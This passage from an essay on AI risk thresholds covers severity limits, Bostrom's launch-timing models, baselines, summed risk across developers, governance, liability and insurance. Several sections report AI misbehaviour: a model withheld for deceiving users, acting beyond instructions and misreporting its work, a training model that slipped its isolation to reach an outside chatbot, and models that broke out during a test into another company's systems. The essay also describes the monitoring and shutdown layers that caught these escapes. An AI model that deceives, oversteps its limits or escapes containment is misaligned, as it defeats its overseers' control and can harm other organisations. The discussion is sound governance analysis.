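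Another remedy is to put an upper bound on severity. If no outcome can count as worse than a billion separate deaths, a risk below 1 in 10 billion can never contribute more than 0.1 deaths. But a war that killed two billion people would then count as no worse than one that killed a billion. If severity levels off gradually instead, the larger war counts as worse, but each additional death still counts for less than the one before. This is the reverse of disaster aversion, which makes each additional death count for more. Someone who wants both a bound and disaster aversion has to let severity rise steeply up to some number of deaths and then level off, and it is hard to see what could justify any particular number.

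### Harm that nobody can undo

A regulator could also set a separate limit for irreversible harm, whatever its expected value. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Acceptable Misalignment* for robots that keep learning after the design work ends. They think a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, while fairly frequent failures may be tolerable if people can contain and easily repair them. Besides probability and severity, they consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable those people are, how long the effects last, and whether small risks could accumulate into a large one.

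Taken literally, the rule forbids too much, because every death is irreversible and a robot that drives a car or lifts a patient will always have some chance of causing one. The rule is more plausible if it covers only harms that stop a society from correcting its mistakes. After the invented attack, governments could still withdraw the system and change the rules, although this wouldn't help the thousand dead. Extinction would leave nobody to do so. Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages so that the judgement that a risk is acceptable remains open to revision. That process is poorly suited to a risk that could make all revision impossible.

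So a separate limit makes sense, but it still has to be set at some number above zero. That number can be far stricter than expected harm to living people would justify, because a society has to survive its mistakes to learn from them.

People often suggest precaution as well, but in law the precautionary principle is narrower than general caution. As defined in the 1992 Rio Declaration and the EU's founding treaty, it applies when scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect a danger but can't yet prove it. Authorities may then act before they have proof, and often should. Hansson compares this to an airline that suspects a serious defect in an engine and would do better to delay the flight and find nothing than to take off with a faulty engine.

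This helps with fanaticism because it filters dangers by evidence instead of by probability. A story about a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction doesn't qualify, but laboratory results suggesting that a model can help novices make a pathogen do. It helps much less when a well-supported estimate is small, as in the invented case. Safety engineers have another precaution, called inherent safety, that depends less on estimates. For example, they replace a flammable material with one that can't burn instead of guarding it against sparks, because an unforeseen event could still start a fire. A developer could similarly try to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model, provided this didn't remove too much useful biology.

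### Deaths while we wait

The airline's delay makes its passengers a few hours late, but delaying a technology that cures diseases could lead to deaths, so it is not obvious which choice is the cautious one. Bostrom (2026) develops this argument for AI that is far more capable than people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

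His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is about how long they would live if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. With a gain of only 20 years, the break-even risk is still 33%.

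This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In a simplified calculation of this trade-off, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, while 2.5% of people die each year from other causes.

| Years of waiting | Still alive at launch | Risk from the launch | Alive after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
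| 1 | 97.5% | 16% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 95.1% | 12.8% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 10.2% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 90.4% | 8.2% | 83.0% |

A person's chance of survival is highest after a three-year delay. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk is very high and falls slowly. He often recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can make the fastest progress on safety once they have the actual system to study. Safety tests improve the result further if those in charge will wait when a system fails.

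Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper by Charles Jones on a related trade-off, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. At 1% a year, the risk would add up to about 33% over 40 years. The best choice in Jones's model depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who are already rich gain little from becoming richer and would lose everything by dying, so they should accept much less risk for growth. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner tolerates far more risk, because people also stand to live longer.

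Most of Bostrom's conclusions depend on counting only people alive now. He leaves future generations for later work, and notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be best for them if waiting reduced the risk of extinction. He also says that the models don't by themselves imply any policy, since a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the later paper as a case for rushing ahead, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

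The argument about delay also applies to smaller releases. Suppose the invented system would prevent ten deaths a year, and its developer needs a year to reduce the risk of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Ten people would die because of the delay, and the lower risk would prevent about 0.1 expected deaths a year, so it would take a century to prevent ten. A supporter of strict societal limits has to accept such results or let benefits raise the limit. But the developer needs evidence that the system would save those ten people and that a limited release, to hospitals for example, would not.

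### Benefits to some, catastrophe for all

Most commercial products offer far smaller benefits than 1,400 years of life, but releasing one could pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even if it added to the risk of extinction. Suppose a system is worth $100 to each of 100 million users, or $10 billion in total, and raises the probability of human extinction by 1 in 10 million. The expected harm is 800 deaths, counting only the 8 billion people alive now. At $10 million per life, that is $8 billion, which is less than the benefits.

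The developer could in theory pay everyone alive $1 in advance for the risk and still leave its users better off overall. But if everyone died, nobody would be left to compensate, and paying people alive now would not compensate those who would never be born.

Bostrom's argument is stronger than this one because he compares deaths with deaths and assumes that the people who run the risk also get the benefit. But how much risk each person should accept depends on how long they have left to live. If a launch would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, but someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor tend to have less to lose.

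The comparison with surgery fails here because nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, whereas a patient decides for herself and a healthy person in the waiting room can go home. The people who decide on a launch may also be unusually willing to gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that deploying artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) could be a rational gamble for humanity at a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

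Average life expectancy can also rise when most people gain nothing. Suppose only one person in eight would get the therapies and live 1,400 years, while everyone else kept their 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 210 years, so by Bostrom's method the launch would raise the average as long as the risk was below 81%. But seven people in eight would face that risk and get no extra years. Hansson would not allow this, because he requires that each person exposed to a risk benefit from the arrangement. To meet this condition, the developer would have to get the therapies to the other seven, or lower the risk until some other benefit they actually receive was worth it.

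## Who sets the limit, and what is counted against it

In late 2026, developers mostly set the limits on catastrophic risk from their own models and add up the risks that count towards those limits. The laws that apply to them specify how severe a harm must be to count, but largely leave developers to decide what probability of such a harm is acceptable.

### Severity without probability

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition sets a number for severity but not for probability. The word "material" excludes far-fetched dangers, but a developer can't tell from it whether a 1 in 10,000 chance counts.

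The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm, which would have left courts to decide what probability was too high. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

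These figures determine which harms the laws cover, and the invented attack, which kills a thousand people, is far above both. They don't limit how likely such an attack is allowed to be. The definitions also cover only single incidents, so they exclude some large harms. If criminals used a model to defraud two million people of $1,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

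OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same severity threshold as California: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The company writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its criteria for accepting a risk include no maximum probability. Instead, the company sorts models into tiers by ability. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

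OpenAI builds in some caution by treating a model as having reached a tier if it can't rule that out. It also treats the result of a single ability test as a lower bound, since users may later get more out of the model than the testers did. But these margins concern what the model can do, not how much risk OpenAI would accept from a model whose abilities it knew exactly.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the probability-severity view. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words. They must then define measurable tiers for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. They choose and justify these tiers themselves, but must base them on the model's capabilities. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional, so a company must estimate probability but need not set a limit on it.

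The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines several "critical capability levels" by whether a model would add expected harm at a severe scale, but it gives no figure for the added harm or for what scale counts as severe. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to separate the safeguards it will maintain on its own from those it thinks the whole industry would need. It also promised regular public reports on the risks from its models.

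| Document | Severity | Probability | What the developer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material", no figure | Its own published framework |
| RAISE Act (New York), as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Unreasonable", no figure | Its own safety protocol |
| EU code of practice | Estimate required, no limit | Estimate required, no limit | Tiers of capability that it chooses |
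| OpenAI's governance framework | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion | Estimated, no limit | Tiers of capability |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | "Severe", no figure | No limit | Critical capability levels |
| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Described in words | No limit | Capabilities, safeguards and risk reports |

None of the six sets a risk threshold, but California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each developer chooses its own limit, and the state can enforce it. This constrains a company that wants to relax its rules just before a launch, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little.

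Other rules leave the same gap. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, deliberately leaves organisations, communities and regulators to decide how much risk is tolerable. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but does not fully set out the principles for that judgement.

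### A release that failed its tests

A developer can cancel a launch over a safety limit that isn't stated as a probability. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting what it had done.

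GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because of its behaviour, whereas four weeks earlier OpenAI had applied a threshold based on capability. *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards for release.

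Neither evaluation measures the probability that someone will be harmed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supports the decision but notes that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. He compares OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail. Because all brakes sometimes fail, a carmaker has to decide how often is too often. OpenAI evidently made a similar decision about deception, but outsiders don't know what limit it set or whether it did so before seeing the results.

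Comparing a new model with the previous one is also weak protection by itself. Suppose two models each deceive users in 1% of tasks. If the newer one can also take over bank accounts, its deceptions are more dangerous, but comparing the deception rates would not show this. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release of its newest model because of test results, which is better evidence of a working limit than a published promise.

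On the day it confirmed this decision, the company called on developers to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents the ideal form of this documentation as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

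A safety case for the hypothetical release would start from a claim such as "this release adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people". The developer would divide it into smaller claims, one for each step in its risk model, and attach evidence to each. But somebody has to choose the figure in the first claim before the argument can begin. If the developer writes only that the risk is "acceptable", the same documents could support almost any release. Safety cases therefore make a risk threshold more useful but don't replace it.

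OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's current safeguards. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model passes through research, use by staff and public release, and both the model and its safeguards need a safety review before it moves to each stage. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what it does. If the company can't produce enough evidence that the model is safe, it may halt training or withhold the release.

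An incident on 20 September shows how the layers can work. A model in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Isolation had failed, but monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. It then took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is useful evidence for a safety case, and far more specific than a general claim that several safeguards are better than one. However, it concerns training, and a developer can't recall a model's published answers that quickly.

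Insiders still make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The company began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November it brought in assessors from four outside organisations, including the evaluation group METR, to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules for these assessors on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such assessors can find out whether the company's evidence meets the standard that the company itself has chosen.

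### Compared with what?

A developer that estimates a release's risk usually estimates its marginal risk, so it has to choose a baseline. Suppose the chance of the invented attack this year is 1 in 10,000 with the models already on the market, and would be 0.2 in 10,000 with only the tools of 2021. Suppose also that a rival is about to release an equivalent system. Either release alone would raise the chance to 2 in 10,000, but both would raise it only to 2.1 in 10,000, because a group that already has one system gains little from the other.

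| Baseline | Chance without the release (per 10,000) | Chance with it (per 10,000) | Marginal risk (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Models on the market today | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Today's models and the rival's next one | 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the release exceeds it 18 times over on the first baseline and just meets it on the last, even though the system, its safeguards and its possible attackers are the same on every baseline.

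The last baseline is the right one if the rival has already released its system. Holding back would then deprive the developer's users of a good product and reduce the chance of an attack by only 0.1 in 10,000. But if neither company has released yet, each can expect the other to do so and report a marginal risk of 0.1 in 10,000. The two reports add up to 0.2 in 10,000, while the two releases together raise the chance by 1.1 in 10,000. The reports therefore leave out more than four fifths of the new risk, even though each company has described its own contribution correctly, given what it expects the other to do.

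Repeated comparisons can hide even more. Imagine a rule that lets a developer release any model that makes an attack at most 10% more likely than it is with the models already available. Forty releases that each use the full allowance would multiply the risk by

1.1⁴⁰ ≈ 45,

which takes a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 220. Every release would pass.

OpenAI has tried to guard against this. The 2025 version of its framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change to its safeguards, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents a race in which each company undercuts the other. But it also ties a careful company's standard to that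 of the least careful one, and the company judges what counts as a meaningful increase against a risk that the rival has already raised.

A fixed baseline would reveal the gradual increase. OpenAI uses one for biological weapons, comparing how much a model helps novices with how much unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would help them, so a rival's release can't change the baseline. But almost every frontier model may eventually exceed it, and it would then no longer help a developer distinguish one dangerous model from another. A fixed baseline could also count against a new model that is safer than those it replaces.

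A developer deciding on a single release needs to know what difference that release would make, so it should compare the world with that release to the world as it is. Someone also has to compare the world with all the releases to a world with none of them.

### Forty releases a year

If ten developers each make four releases like the invented one in a year, the chance of at least one such attack is

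1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.4%,

or about 1 in 250, and the expected harm is four deaths a year. Each developer sees only its own four releases and a chance of 0.04%. If the systems stayed in use for five years at the same risk and developers kept releasing at the same pace, 200 of them would be available, and the yearly chance would be about 2%.

Adding the risks in this way assumes that each release attracts attackers of its own. The developer in the invented case guessed that there would be ten attempts a year and that one attacker in ten would get past the safeguards. If the same ten groups simply tried all forty systems, the total would be smaller, though each group would also have forty sets of safeguards to test and would need to defeat only one. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all forty hold against a given group is

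0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%,

so nearly every group gets through somewhere. With the developer's other guesses unchanged, the yearly chance of an attack is then about 1 in 1,000. That is a quarter of the simple sum and still ten times the figure on any one developer's form.

Suppose a regulator decides that the total risk from new releases may not exceed 1 in 1,000 a year, and adds up the individual risks as a cautious estimate of that total. The forty releases together come to four times the limit, so the regulator has to ration the permitted risk.

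| Way of sharing | What a developer gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equally per release | 1 in 40,000 for each of the forty | Dividing one product into two releases doubles the allowance |
| Equally per developer | 1 in 10,000 a year for each of the ten | A company can split in two, and newcomers shrink everyone's share |
| First come, first served | 1 in 10,000 for each of the first ten releases, nothing for the rest | Rewards haste |
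| By auction | As much as it will pay for | Favours rich companies and pays them to underestimate risk |
| By benefit to the people exposed | Whatever the regulator thinks its system merits | Slow, disputable and open to lobbying |

The auction has a precedent in the tradable permits that governments have used to limit pollution. A developer that can make its system safer cheaply would do so and sell its spare allowance, and the state could spend the auction proceeds on the people at risk, for instance on vaccines. But a power station can measure its emissions, whereas a developer has to estimate its risk, and such estimates can vary widely. In Murray and colleagues' simulation of ransomware losses, the high estimate was about 200 times the low one. With that much room for choice, developers will produce lower estimates when doing so is worth money.

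Sharing by benefit fits Hansson's ethics best, since he asks what each exposed person gains, but it requires the most judgement. A sensible compromise would give each developer an equal basic allowance and reserve the rest for systems that benefit people who will never use them. The allowance should cover everything a developer has on the market, including older models. The developer could then withdraw an old system to make room for a new one. A developer that had published a model's weights could not withdraw that model and would have to count it every year.

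All of these schemes apply only in the countries that adopt them. If four of the ten developers work in countries that ignore the cap, their sixteen releases add up to 1.6 times the limit even if the other six developers release nothing. A country can block foreign systems at home, but this protects its residents very little, because an attacker abroad can still use those systems to kill them. A cap on total risk therefore needs an international agreement, or at least one among the few countries where frontier developers work.

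### Accepted by whom?

A total limit also needs an authority over all developers, because one developer has no right to demand its rivals' risk estimates and no power to reduce their shares. This is the most practical argument for giving the task to governments. The moral argument is that a government, unlike a developer with a product to sell, is at least accountable to some of the people exposed. In the Science Media Centre's round-up, Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI and health, asks for regulation "led by governments and not by AI companies". Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra but wants independent oversight so that such choices don't depend on a voluntary process.

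EU law also limits what regulators can demand. Mougan and colleagues explain that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A regulator may therefore require a particular test of a model only if it expects to learn something from the test, no equally informative test would burden the company less, and the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit. The regulator may consider how far a company's constraints are "self-inflicted". For example, a developer that announced its launch date before testing would have little ground to object that the tests would delay the launch.

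These rules protect developers from arbitrary demands and give a court something to review. But they govern how much evidence a regulator may require, not how much risk it may permit. Even on the question of evidence, Mougan and colleagues conclude that the final balance requires a value judgement. Elected governments have a better claim to make such judgements than companies do, but an attack could kill people in a hundred countries, and most of those people have no vote in California or the EU.

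Developers can reasonably reply that they can't wait, because someone has to decide on the models being released now. Current laws contain no limit on probability, and developers know more about their models than any regulator. A company's standard can also become the basis for a public one. METR proposed that companies write scaling policies years before California required them to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and says that it will meanwhile develop standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also says that it wants public institutions to test models before release.

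This reply justifies developers only in setting limits on themselves, though it seems to justify more. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, because people outside the company have no general right to a new product. It hardly matters who chose a threshold when a developer uses it to stop a release. But if the developer cites its own threshold to defend a release, the people exposed to the risk can fairly ask who authorised it to choose for them. Until the law catches up, a company's own threshold can therefore limit what it releases but does little to justify a release.

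Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 giving government part of the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

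The worry about regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve themselves, is reasonable. Suppose that complying with a law costs $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily absorb that, while a start-up with $30 million would probably close or sell to the bigger company. Barez also warns against regulatory capture, though he favours more oversight. The worry applies more to some of Amodei's proposals than to others. Fixed testing costs could protect Anthropic from small competitors, but a waiting period would first delay whoever has the strongest model, and a power to block training could be used against Anthropic. A legislature could reduce the danger by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

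The charge of self-interest is a reason not to let companies set the limits, but it isn't a reason to have no rules, since a proposal can benefit its author and still be right. A government with the power to block risky training would have to decide how much risk is too much, and at present it would have few figures to start from except those that developers and their advisers have suggested.

Like Hansson, Van Lier and colleagues distinguish the risks that people accept from those that are acceptable, which raises a difficulty for both companies and governments. Following the philosopher Behnam Taebi, they point out that a company, a market or even a majority may accept a technology because the people it endangers lack information or have no realistic alternative. Whether the remaining risk is justified also depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection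 or redress. If a billion people used chatbots, that would show that they find them useful, but not whether non-users have accepted a risk of attack, let alone whether they should.

The people exposed therefore need some say of their own. A regulator could choose a few hundred by lot, including people who never use AI, give them the developer's estimates and the critics' replies, and ask them which risks they would tolerate for which benefits. Unlike the developer, they would have no launch date to meet. They might also know things the experts don't, such as that a promised medical benefit won't reach a district without a clinic.

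The same distinction explains why a panel can't settle the matter alone. Its vote is another fact about what people accept. If 290 of 300 members approved a release that endangered only the people living below one old dam, those people would still have their complaint. Participation is most useful for choosing among limits that already protect each person, and for setting the total that everyone shares. It also needs to be repeated, because conditions change. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that begins to burn children as summers get hotter. OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release would no longer hold. If it published them, outsiders could watch for them too.

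### Paying for harm afterwards

A government that doesn't trust anyone's risk estimate could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of setting a threshold. In theory, this would work well without the regulator knowing the probability of an attack. At the same $10 million per life as before, the invented attack would cost $10 billion. A developer certain to pay in full would face an expected bill of $1 million a year, so it would buy any safeguard that removed the risk for less. If it misled itself about the probability, its own money would be at stake.

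In practice the developer's expected cost is much smaller. A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $200,000 a year, a fifth of the expected harm. The victims would also have to prove that the system contributed to the attack. If the attackers had used three different models and a university library, a court might well be unsure which of them mattered. With a one in four chance of losing the case, the developer's expected cost falls to $50,000 a year, so a safeguard worth $1 million to the public is worth a twentieth of that to the company. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took ordinary care would pay nothing.

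Legislators could fix some of this by making developers liable without proof of carelessness, or by dividing the damages among everyone whose system the attackers used. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company pays while it still can. That would suit a case like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But it only works if smaller accidents happen first, and there may be none before a biological attack.

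Compulsory insurance would help where damages exceed a company's wealth, because the insurer has to be able to pay. The insurer would also estimate the risk itself, and it has a better incentive than the developer to get the estimate right, since it loses money if the estimate is too low and customers if it is too high. It could charge a lower premium to a company that accepts outside testing and refuse to insure one that doesn't.

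The price would be far above the expected harm. To insure the invented release, an insurer needs access to $10 billion. If investors want 2% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium is at least

$1 million + 2% × $10 billion = $201 million a year.

An insurer that uses the same reserve for fifty unrelated risks, such as storms and earthquakes, needs only about $4 million from each to pay its investors. But the risks from frontier systems are linked, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat several, and the insurer could face many claims at once. It would want to limit its cover, as insurers do for nuclear plants, where governments commonly cap the operator's liability or cover part of the rest. If the law required cover of only $1 billion, the premium would reflect a tenth of the harm.

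For fraud, faulty advice and most cyberattacks, these arrangements could do much of what a risk threshold does, because such harms are frequent enough for insurers to learn their cost and money can repair a good part of the damage. For a harm that kills a thousand people, they support the families and provide an additional check on the developer's estimate. A million deaths would cost $10 trillion on the same valuation, which is more than any private insurer could pay, so the price of insurance would no longer reflect the risk. At that scale, only a limit that applies before release would help.

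Insurers might also refuse to cover frontier systems at any price a developer could afford. If insurance were compulsory, that refusal would block a release just as a legal threshold would. Investors would then have set the limit, based on how much money they could stand to lose.
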